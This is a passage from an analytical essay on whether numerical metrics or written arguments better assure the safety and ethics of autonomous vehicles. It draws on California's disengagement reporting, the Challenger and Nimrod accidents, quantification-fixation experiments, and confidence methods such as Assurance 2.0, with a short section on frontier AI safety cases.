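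It is unclear how much weight a regulator should give such a demand. Most of the people who answered in 2018 had never seen a driverless car, and it is easy to ask for a hundredfold improvement when the question mentions no cost. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the association of American state highway safety offices, criticizes people for expecting the machines to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers.

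There may be a better reason for the answers, though. People who choose to drive accept the risk from their own mistakes and have some control over it. A pedestrian has no control over a company's software and gets none of its revenue. It isn't irrational to ask for a larger margin before accepting such a risk. But this reason supports a larger margin for pedestrians than for passengers, which isn't possible with a single multiple for everybody.

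### Words and figures in the law

The law has mostly not set a multiple. In the United States, regulators set numerical tests for particular equipment and otherwise look for defects that pose an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that American regulators have not historically considered a vehicle's overall risk balance when making these decisions. A lower total of harm would not have made Tesla's rolling stops acceptable to them.

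The United Nations rules of June 2026 compare machines with people, but their standards, a "competent" human driver and no "unreasonable" risk, are stated in words rather than numbers. An authority has to interpret both, and having fewer crashes than the average driver does not by itself show that a fleet meets either.

Britain's standard is the "careful and competent" driver, and a Statement of Safety Principles is meant to make that phrase more specific. This standard is more demanding than the German one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In the example of the city with 10 injuries on average and 7 among sober and attentive drivers, a taxi that caused 8 would have a positive risk balance but do worse than a careful driver.

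In Britain, the Law Commission also addressed how risk is distributed. Koopman and Widen report that in 2022 it recommended that automated vehicles should not transfer risk to vulnerable groups. It proposed two routes to approval, one through international technical standards and the other through assurance of "at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection". Equivalence suggests a numerical comparison, but an assessor would first have to decide which risks to compare, and for whom.

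Turning "careful and competent" into a crash rate is harder still. Waymo already compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, to assess how well they avoid collisions in particular situations. It does not publish an equivalent comparison of crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel. Police records show how many crashes involved alcohol, but mileage totals don't separate sober driving from drunk driving.

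## Whether a number displaces the reasoning behind it

If someone worked out the crash rate of careful and competent drivers, a British assessor could compare a robo-taxi fleet's rate with it in one line. The rest of the assurance case, on cyclists, privacy and delayed ambulances, might run to hundreds of pages, and a busy minister would probably read only the comparison. Even a valid comparison could therefore draw attention away from everything else in the case.

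A number could displace the reasoning behind it in several ways. The minister may give the crash rate too much weight because it is a number. The taxi company, knowing this, may improve the rate in ways that don't make anyone safer. Or the company's engineers may come to think, after a few years, that a low crash rate is all that safety means. Each problem needs its own remedy, because training the minister wouldn't stop the company from gaming the rate, and penalties for gaming wouldn't change the minds of engineers who sincerely equate a low rate with safety.

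### Extra weight for whatever has a number

The best evidence concerns people like the minister. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) report 21 preregistered experiments with about 23,000 participants. (Linda Chang, the lead author, is not the philosopher Chang who wrote about incommensurable values.) Participants typically chose between two options, each better in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to show as a number and which to show in words or pictures.

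In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a cheap hotel and a better-rated one that cost four times as much. Only the format of the prices and ratings varied. When the price was a number and the rating was a row of stars, 33.0% chose the expensive hotel. When the rating was a number and the price was a row of cash symbols, 51.6% did.

Chang and colleagues measure the size of such differences with a statistic called *h*, which compares two proportions:

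h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

For the hotels, h is 0.38. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The values reported for the main experiments range from about 0.25 to 0.62. The lowest comes from an experiment in which participants hired a worker and earned money according to the worker's score in a trivia game. They saw each candidate's scores for maths and for judging angles, and the maths score predicted trivia performance better. Participants who saw the angles score as a number relied on it more and earned 6% less than those who saw the maths score as a number.

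In the experiment most relevant to assurance cases, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the company, and the other was more likely to stay.

| How participants saw the two likelihoods | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Both in numbers | 27.9% |
| Advancement in numbers, staying in words | 44.2% |
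| Staying in numbers, advancement in words | 21.8% |

The first two figures do not differ significantly. The distortion appeared only when the formats were mixed, even though participants had a key showing, for instance, that "almost certain" meant 95%. This is a problem for combining argument and measurement. A formula like the Metric of Evil uses only numbers and a purely written case uses only words, but a combined case may give the risk of injury as a rate and the intrusion on privacy as an adjective, the kind of mixture that skewed people's choices.

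Chang and colleagues call the bias *quantification fixation* and attribute it partly to how easy numbers are to compare. When participants chose between two plans for a park, they tended to prefer the plan that did better on the numerical score, as long as the scores were simple, like 75/100 and 25/100. When the same scores appeared as 51/68 and 23/92, the preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. In another experiment, people who felt comfortable with numbers showed a stronger bias, but skill with numbers made no detectable difference.

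None of these studies tested expert assessors. Most participants were online workers who spent a few minutes on a survey, though some visited laboratories and one sample was representative of American adults. A safety assessor may spend weeks on a case, discuss it with colleagues and have to give written reasons, any of which might weaken the bias. On the other hand, engineers are probably more comfortable with numbers than most people. Chang and colleagues suggest that the bias could vanish or reverse in ethical trade-offs, because people may find it distasteful to rely on numbers there. The size of the effect in a review of a robo-taxi's ethics is still unknown.

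### Targets, habits and common units

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. People now usually quote a broader version, known as *Goodhart's law*: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A city might judge a taxi company by how long wheelchair users wait on average. The company could reduce that average by buying more taxis with ramps, or by refusing bookings from distant suburbs, where wheelchair users wait longest. Refusing those bookings would improve the average because the passengers with the worst service would no longer be counted. Checking the metric's construct validity beforehand would not prevent this, because average waits may be a good sign of fair service until the company has a reason to manipulate them.

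The company in this example is cynical, but it still knows the difference between a good score and a good service. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different problem, *value capture*, in which people or institutions start with rich, vague values, meet a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begin to reason from that instead. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring mainly about steps. Without intending to cheat, staff at a taxi company might forget that the average wait was supposed to stand for something else, and reject a telephone line for disabled passengers because it would not change the average.

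The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens study an earlier stage, *commensuration*, in which people express different qualities in a common unit. This makes large decisions manageable by discarding information, but it can also exclude an objection altogether. Espeland wrote about a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded the land of a Yavapai community. Planners could put a price on the land, but many Yavapai regarded it as part of who they were and objected to pricing it at all, so offering more money would not have answered their objection.

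Value capture and commensuration are harder to test than quantification fixation, because an experimenter can randomise how a hotel's price appears more easily than what a company has cared about for ten years. The evidence on them consists mainly of cases, and a good one comes from California.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing automated vehicles on its roads to report each year how far the vehicles had driven and how often they "disengaged". *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a news release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes a disengagement as a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure or other concern. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that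 followed the narrower description would have reported fewer disengagements for the same driving.

The reports also excluded driving in simulation, on private roads and in other states, as well as driving by services running under a deployment permit, which are likely to use a company's most mature vehicles.

The press nevertheless divided miles by disengagements and ranked the companies every year. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement to Waymo's 13,000 or so. But Baidu's figure was based on only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles. If disengagements occur independently, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. Baidu's lead could therefore easily have been luck, even if both companies had counted disengagements in the same way.

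Companies used the counts when it suited them. Early in 2017, Waymo publicised a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles. By 2020 it was saying that the metric gave little insight into what its cars could do, and a founder of its competitor Cruise had said it was a myth that the metric showed whether a car was ready. The criticism was fair, because a company could improve its figure without improving the car, either by driving on easier streets or by telling its safety drivers to wait until they were sure something was wrong before taking over.

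| | Cautious drivers | Drivers told to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that require a takeover | 40 | 40 |
| Failures the driver catches | 38 | 33 |
| Failures the driver misses | 2 | 7 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 62 | 12 |
| Reported disengagements | 100 | 45 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 2,222 |

The published figure more than doubles while the number of missed failures rises from two to seven. During testing, public safety depends mostly on the driver's readiness to intervene, and every intervention worsens the metric. It is hard to know whether any company did this, because the reports don't include missed failures.

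The California DMV began by revising its rules. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* criticized "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations", and the final version concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". On 28 April 2026 the state adopted new regulations, set out in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now report system failures, hard braking, collisions, mileage and vehicles that get stuck. Police can also issue a notice when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. According to the legal site Inside Global Tech, these notices began on 1 July 2026, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

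The closest replacement for the disengagement count is a count of takeovers in response to malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably. This is an improvement because it removes the penalty for precautionary takeovers. But in the example above, the company would report 38 failures with cautious drivers and 33 with hesitant ones, so it would still look better when its drivers missed more failures. Someone at the company also has to decide whether each takeover was a response to a malfunction or a precaution. The department says stakeholders who commented on the draft had asked for this metric.

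The hard braking metric also has a loophole. A company reports hard braking only if the vehicle slows by at least 3 m/s while decelerating at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. From 35 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 15 metres, while one that never exceeds 4.9 m/s² needs about 25 metres but has no hard braking to report. The car that brakes more gently might hit more pedestrians, but the collision reports would show that.

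The regulations also require a company to test ordinary cars for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and then at least 50,000 miles without one, before it applies for commercial deployment. Meeting this minimum is not good evidence that the cars are safe, though someone could mistake it for that. Judging by the human crash rate in the independent study of Waymo, a fleet that crashed five times as often as human drivers would have a better than one in three chance of driving 50,000 miles without a police-reportable crash. California also asks for a written safety case, and a reviewer would have to rely on it for most of the reasons to trust the vehicles.

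### One in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had leaked through. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident, and his appendix to its report discussed how NASA had estimated the risk.

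Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one vehicle. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, a rate of about 1 in 68.

Some data supported the higher estimates of failure. A safety official started with the record of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which about 1 in 25 failed, and reduced the rate to 1 in 100 to allow for better technology and more careful inspection. NASA replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was necessarily close to 1. The managers had presented a requirement as if it were a measurement, and Feynman wondered whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

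Another number led NASA officials to treat a reason for concern as reassurance. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through, and officials took this to mean that the ring had a safety factor of three. Engineers normally use that phrase for something like a bridge that can carry three times its intended load without damage. The designers had not intended the O-rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the joint was not working as designed.

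The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, argued that the O-rings might not seal in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he was asked to quantify his concern and couldn't. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. This resembles quantification fixation among experts, but schedule pressure and deference to NASA were also involved, and there is no way to test whether presenting the evidence differently would have changed the decision.

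The Challenger accident is weaker evidence against measurement than it first appears, because NASA had mostly relied on qualitative reviews of critical parts instead of calculating the probability of losing a Shuttle. It might have done better to take the numbers more seriously and ask where the estimate of 1 in 100,000 came from.

### What the figures can bring to light

A better count could have helped Boisjoly's side. The commission later found that O-rings had shown heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The pattern was hard to see because the people discussing the launch had looked at the flights with damage and largely ignored those without.

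Prose can also conceal harm when it states a duty but omits how often anyone fulfils it. California now requires companies to respond within 30 seconds when emergency workers call about a driverless vehicle. During drafting, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, urged the department to collect monthly figures on how many calls connected within 30 seconds, one minute or two minutes. Without these figures, a company could accurately describe its procedure for answering firefighters' calls while some firefighters waited beside a stationary taxi.

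Similar complaints led some legislators to ask for more data. *CA AB3061*, a California bill from the 2023–24 session, would have made companies report every collision, traffic violation and disengagement. It noted that driverless vehicles had blocked intersections and obstructed emergency vehicles. Even a poor metric gives outsiders something to question, and people delayed by the vehicles would otherwise have had mainly the company's own account.

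Goodhart's law can apply to written arguments too. If an assessor approves cases that mention "stakeholder engagement" and queries those that don't, companies will learn to write the phrase. The California department wants manufacturers to describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but doesn't require them to submit all of it, because it may be highly technical and voluminous. This is reasonable, but it rewards manufacturers that describe their evidence well. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported that the revised draft allowed the department to bring in outside experts to evaluate safety cases, and an expert may notice when a fluent description has little evidence behind it. Still, a tailored argument may be harder to detect than a gamed number, because another analyst can recalculate the number.

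### Safeguards and what is known about them

One proposed safeguard is to use several metrics, so that gaming one makes another worse. For example, a car that brakes gently to avoid reportable hard-braking events will have more collisions. This works only if the metrics conflict in this way and someone reads them together. A company with many metrics can also publicize only the ones that make it look good.

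Another way to keep a number from displacing the reasoning is to avoid a single total. A combined score would let good driving on city streets make up for dangerous driving on motorways. California's new rules allow the department to restrict a fleet's size, speed or location separately. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo's vehicles from state freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo's low overall injury rate did not rule out a problem on one type of road.

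A metric could also come with a stated purpose and an expiry date. Safety performance indicators already have a purpose, because each one tests a particular claim. The California department says its disengagement reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but a journalist with the mileage and disengagement counts could compare companies anyway. An expiry date might have been more useful. A regulator can learn something from counting takeovers when cars fail every few miles, but much less once failures are rare and most takeovers are precautionary. The annual reports lasted more than a decade, and with an earlier deadline someone would have had to argue for keeping them. But replacing a metric makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

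Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* draws a simpler lesson from the experiments by Chang and colleagues: anyone presenting a choice should stress the size of whatever they can't quantify. For example, an assurance case could describe in detail what the cameras record of a child walking to school, and put that description beside the crash rate instead of in an appendix.

There don't seem to be any trials of these safeguards with people who assess autonomous systems, but Chang and colleagues tested some related changes on the general public. The bias persisted when participants had to wait ten seconds to consider the options, when a range replaced a precise number, and when a key translated the words into numbers. It weakened when the numbers were hard to compare, but doing this in an assurance case would make the case harder to read, which few people would want.

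The distortion disappeared when both attributes were in the same format. For a taxi company, this would mean either giving privacy a score, though it is hard to measure, or describing the injury rate as "low" and leaving the city council to guess how low. A council could perhaps read the case twice, once with the figures and once with only words, and discuss any decision that changed.

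## Whether a written argument can be trusted without numbers

A council that reads an assurance case without its figures has only the reasoning to judge, and it may mistake good writing for good reasoning. The risk is greatest when everyone involved already believes the conclusion, as in a well-documented example from British military aviation.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The government commissioned a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

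The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*, which quotes Haddon-Cave's review. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The text of his 2013 speech, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, adds that the work produced a large amount of paper supporting the aircraft's safety but missed obvious risks.

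Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. The accident therefore doesn't show that written safety cases are useless. It is also unclear whether more numbers would have helped, since what reassured people was a number, the thirty years of flying.

### How people judge arguments

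Even reviewers with no stake in the conclusion may judge inconsistently. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski with 31 master's students. The students, in three groups, rated the conclusions of short arguments on a five-point scale, and rated some of them twice. The second rating typically differed from the first by between 0.62 and 1.03 points, depending on the kind of argument. (This is a root-mean-square average, which gives large differences extra weight.)

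The students were not professional assessors, and experienced reviewers might be more consistent. But these figures compare each student's ratings only with that student's own earlier ones. Two reviewers with different training or values could easily disagree more.

A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. In *Computer Science meets Philosophy*, Rushby recalls a psychological test about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is a fallacy because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Rushby defends them on the grounds that they are judging how well the description supports each claim, which is a reasonable way to use evidence. But a reviewer who judges an assurance case this way may find it more convincing as it gets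 longer, even though each extra claim that has to be true makes it less likely that they all are.

### Ten claims and a forgotten group

Suppose the ethical case for a robo-taxi service depends on ten claims, one for each affected group, that nobody in the group could reasonably reject the service. The main claim is true only if all ten are, and an assessor is 95% confident in each.

If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. But they may not be independent. Imagine 100 equally likely ways that things could turn out, with each claim false in five of them:

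| How the claims are related | Outcomes in which all ten are true |
|---|---|
| No two claims are ever false together | 50 |
| The claims are independent | About 60 |
| The claims are always false together | 95 |

If an assessor is 95% confident in each of ten claims, the confidence that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The lowest value comes from adding up the ten 5% doubts, and the highest is the confidence in any single claim.

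Suppose the company forgot the street traders outside the station, who will lose their pitches to the taxis' pick-up bays. No figure in the calculation changes, because none of them measures anything about the traders. If the traders have a reasonable objection, the main claim is false, whatever the result of the calculation.

The assessor could add an eleventh claim, that the list of groups is complete, and give it 0.95 as well. If the claims are independent, the total falls from 0.60 to 0.57, which at least records a doubt. But an assessor who had never thought of the traders would have entered 0.95 whether or not the company had left them out.

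### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram that can represent how claims are related. Each node is something uncertain, and each arrow marks a dependence. A table for each node gives its probability for every combination of states of the nodes it depends on. When someone enters new evidence, software recalculates the other probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example from software testing. Engineers use the same specification to write the software and to create a "test oracle", which checks whether each test result is correct. If the specification is wrong, the software is more likely to be wrong and the oracle is less likely to detect it. Separate probabilities for the software and the oracle would not account for this connection.

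Such a network needs many numbers, and Bloomfield and Rushby say theirs were "plucked from the air". One of their results also contradicts their printed inputs. They give faulty software a 5% chance of passing the tests if the oracle is correct and a 30% chance if it is not, so its overall chance must lie between the two. They report 33%, but the printed inputs give about 14%. Readers can catch such an error with simple arithmetic, but they have no way to check inputs that nobody measured.

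*Dempster-Shafer theory* deals with missing information. If an assessor gives a probability of 0.6 that a service is fair, the probability that it is unfair must be 0.4, even if the assessor has no evidence of unfairness. The theory instead lets the assessor assign 0.6 to "fair", 0.1 to "unfair" and 0.3 to "one or the other". The *belief* that the service is fair is then 0.6. The *plausibility* that it is fair is 1 minus the belief that it is unfair, or 0.9. The gap between 0.6 and 0.9 represents what the assessor doesn't know.

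The theory can go badly wrong when reviewers disagree. Suppose one reviewer assigns 0.99 to "acceptable" and 0.01 to "acceptable after changes", while another assigns 0.99 to "unacceptable" and 0.01 to "acceptable after changes". Dempster's rule combines their figures by multiplying them, discarding the contradictory pairs and rescaling the rest. Only "acceptable after changes" is left, so it gets a belief of 1, even though both reviewers thought it very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many other rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details are still unsettled.

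### Testing the methods with counterexamples

In a review that appeared as a journal article in 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related ideas, and one used weighted averages. The researchers who proposed the methods had mostly supported each with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the answers stayed plausible.

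They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. They found none for the other three, but two of these had no worked example to start from, and the third had one that was unsuitable for altering.

In one counterexample from Graydon and Holloway, a system has 21 hazards, with good evidence that engineers have dealt with each. The claim that the system is safe scores 0.801 under the method. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard very poor, reducing its score from 0.8 to 0.05. The overall score fell only to 0.765, which is still acceptable under the method. Next they described 19 of the well-managed hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the overall score fell to 0.079.

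Another method is to judge a list of hazards by criteria such as whether different people wrote and checked it and whether there are attendance records for the workshops. Two incompetent engineers could get the highest score if they worked independently and recorded their attendance. This is an extreme example, but the flawed Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser.

A third counterexample resembles the case of the forgotten traders. The method calculated confidence that a system was safe, based on the argument that engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 85% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. The result may therefore barely change even when an assessor strongly suspects that the list is missing something.

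Graydon and Holloway argue that anyone who proposes a method has to show that it works, though they don't claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong. They suggest three tests. Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also get similar results. And systems to which the method assigns higher confidence should have fewer accidents.

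The third test is hard to carry out because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. It would be even harder for ethical claims, since there is no agreed equivalent of an accident.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby think many of these methods fail because they use one calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check the reasoning and search for objections, then calculate probabilities only if the argument passes this review.

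The sub-claims in each step must imply the claim above them, not merely suggest it. If the implication depends on a further condition, the author must state that condition as a *sideclaim*. In the taxi example, the ten claims imply that nobody affected could reasonably reject the service only if the ten groups include everyone affected. Once this condition is written down, a reviewer can ask how the company searched for other groups and whether anyone walked around the station.

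Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. In Rushby's example, Alice sees a clock showing two o'clock and believes that it is two. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater, because Alice would no longer rely on the clock if she knew. An argument is *indefeasible* if no credible new information would change the reviewers' assessment.

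The team has to answer each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. Small doubts can add up, so the team must also consider how many there are. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten minor warnings from a program that checks software might be tolerable, but a hundred would not be.

To help distinguish strong arguments from merely persuasive ones, Rushby also recommends that reviewers compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The formal version takes the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities. Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence by this test than it seems, because an aircraft with a rare but catastrophic fault could easily have the same record.

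The test also works for ethical evidence. Suppose the taxi company holds a public meeting and nobody objects. If the service is acceptable, the chance that nobody objects might be 90%. But if the meeting is on a Tuesday afternoon, when taxi drivers and street traders are working, the chance might be 80% even if the service is unacceptable. The ratio is about 1.1, so the silence is almost no evidence that the service is acceptable. An evening meeting with an independent chair might reduce the 80% to 20% and raise the ratio to 4.5.

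These percentages are guesses, and a council could see without them that the evening meeting is better evidence. Rushby similarly suggests practising with numerical what-if exercises to sharpen one's judgement, then judging real cases informally.

When Bloomfield and Rushby do calculate, the formula depends on how the sub-claims support the main claim. With three sub-claims held at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, their formulas give very different results:

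| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and their relationship is unknown | At least 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.61 |
| Each deals with a separate, equal share of the concerns | 0.85 |
| Each tackles all the concerns, by independent methods | 0.997 |

An assessor who picked the wrong row could turn serious doubt into near certainty without any new evidence.

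Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the many-hazards counterexample that their reviewers would reject the argument before calculating anything, because nobody could call the badly supported claim true. In the incomplete-list counterexample, their method multiplies the other figures by confidence in the sideclaim, so strong suspicion about the list would bring the result close to zero. These are good replies, but they mean that whether the figure can be trusted depends on the earlier review, which people conduct in words and in which somebody still has to think of the street traders.

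### Safety cases for advanced AI

Recent work on advanced AI models shows how hard it is to reach high numerical confidence in a safety argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help people carry out serious cyberattacks. They examined a small fragment with seven necessary components, and found that 95% confidence in its conclusion would require 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future events, and a complete safety case would contain many more components.

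Bloomfield and Rushby reworked another of their examples, a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This requires detecting a new kind of attack within a day, revising the safety case within five days, and taking the system offline within one more day. Barrett and colleagues had estimated the probabilities at 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives 22%, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that multiplication is correct here because each step depends on the one before. Nobody would accept a safety case on that basis, but the figures help show where work is needed. Raising detection to 90% would bring the total to 41%, so the developer would have to improve the other steps too.

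To make the estimates reproducible, Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates, with language models in place of the experts. Reproducibility is useful, but Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always answered "medium confidence" would also be reproducible. Barrett and colleagues found quantification difficult but thought attempting it could improve a safety case. They also recommend having outside "safety-case red-teamers" look for flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

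In the March 2026 version of their paper, Bloomfield and Rushby still use sound logic and the search for objections as their main criteria, with probability as an additional tool.

### When reviewers disagree about values

Many of these methods apply to the factual parts of an ethical case. It makes sense to ask how confident a reviewer is that the air near the station will stay cleaner, because later readings will show whether the reviewer was right.

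A confidence figure is harder to interpret when the claim is a value judgement. Suppose five reviewers consider whether the taxis' cameras intrude unduly on passers-by. Three are certain that they don't and two are certain that they do. The average confidence that the cameras are acceptable is 0.6, as if the claim were slightly more likely to be true than false. Replacing one reviewer could change the average to 0.4 or 0.8. But the reviewers may agree on what the company records and how long it keeps the recordings, and disagree about how much privacy people are entitled to in a public street. Further measurements might not bring them closer to agreement.

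Averages also depend on how the author divides the claims. Graydon and Holloway consider two sub-claims with confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller sub-claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because engineering arguments usually divide naturally and confidence in the smaller parts would change.

This answer is less convincing for affected groups. A company could divide the residents into ten fairly contented neighbourhoods and leave the taxi drivers as one group, and the drivers' objection would barely affect the average. In PRAISE, one group's reasonable objection is enough to defeat the main claim, so averaging across groups would be a mistake however the company divided them.

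The search for defeaters transfers to ethics much better. "The traders lose their pitches and get nothing in return" can defeat an ethical claim without being quantified. The requirement to state every premise is useful too. If the company argues that the service is acceptable because it will compensate the traders, it must also state the premise that money can make up for losing a pitch a family has held for 40 years. The traders can then dispute that premise.

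Rushby suggests checking an autonomous car's decisions by swapping the age, gender or race of the people involved to see whether they stay the same. A reviewer could try something similar with a written argument. If £5,000 seems fair compensation for a street trader but insulting for a dentist who would lose just as much, the argument probably relies on the trader's low status.

Engineers can often run another test to show that they have removed a hazard, but it is harder to tell when someone has answered an ethical objection. The taxi company might offer the traders £5,000 and mark the matter as closed while the traders still consider it open. An independent chair could make the final decision, which would avoid both letting the company judge its own conduct and giving every objector a veto. The chair could also put the traders' response beside the company's answer in the assurance case.

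Indefeasibility is also a very demanding standard for value judgements, because people can usually imagine a new argument that would change somebody's mind. A more realistic standard might be that every known objection has an answer, and that people outside the company had enough time and money to look for more objections.

Researchers could test whether searching for defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument) helps reviewers notice omissions. They could remove all mention of one affected group from a finished ethical case and give the case to 40 reviewers. Half would search for defeaters, and half would estimate their confidence in each claim. The researchers would then count how many in each half noticed the missing group.

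### Why some people still want a figure

Defenders of quantification can reply that words hide disagreement too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the statistician David Spiegelhalter on the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where differing interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to a major strategic failure. Two reviewers of a taxi service might both call a claim "well supported" when one means 70% and the other 99%. Asking them for numbers would quickly reveal the difference.

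Numbers can also help a team decide how much evidence is enough. Aviation and automotive standards require more rigorous evidence for parts whose failure would be more dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby would use rough probabilities to decide where less evidence is acceptable, but they would still require a sound argument for every part.

Leaving out the chance that an argument is wrong can make a risk look too small. Bloomfield and Rushby include it with a simple formula:

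overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a safety case predicts one serious injury a year, and its reviewers are 95% confident in its argument. If the argument is wrong, they would expect 20 injuries a year. The overall risk is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 injuries a year, almost twice what the safety case predicts. More than half of this comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

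Confidence in an argument can also reduce the amount of road testing needed. Rushby estimates that 100,000 kilometres of driving without a failure, taken alone, give modest confidence that the next 100,000 will also be free of failures. If there is already a good assurance case that the car has no serious faults, 20,000 kilometres give strong confidence. But the calculation requires a probability that the car is free of such faults, and Rushby says finding a credible one still requires research.

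These are good reasons to estimate probabilities for particular purposes, but not to judge whether a system is acceptable from a single figure. According to NCC Group's (2024) slides for a talk by Bloomfield, such calculations are meant to explore assessments and trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that few practitioners in existing surveys and interviews showed much enthusiasm for quantitative methods.

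An ethics panel could use figures in the same limited way. Before discussing the cameras, each member would privately write down how confident they were that the intrusion was not undue. If one wrote 0.9 and another 0.3, the chair would ask both to explain. One might have missed that the company keeps its recordings for a month, which would be quick to correct. If they disagreed about privacy itself, the panel would record both positions and discard the average.
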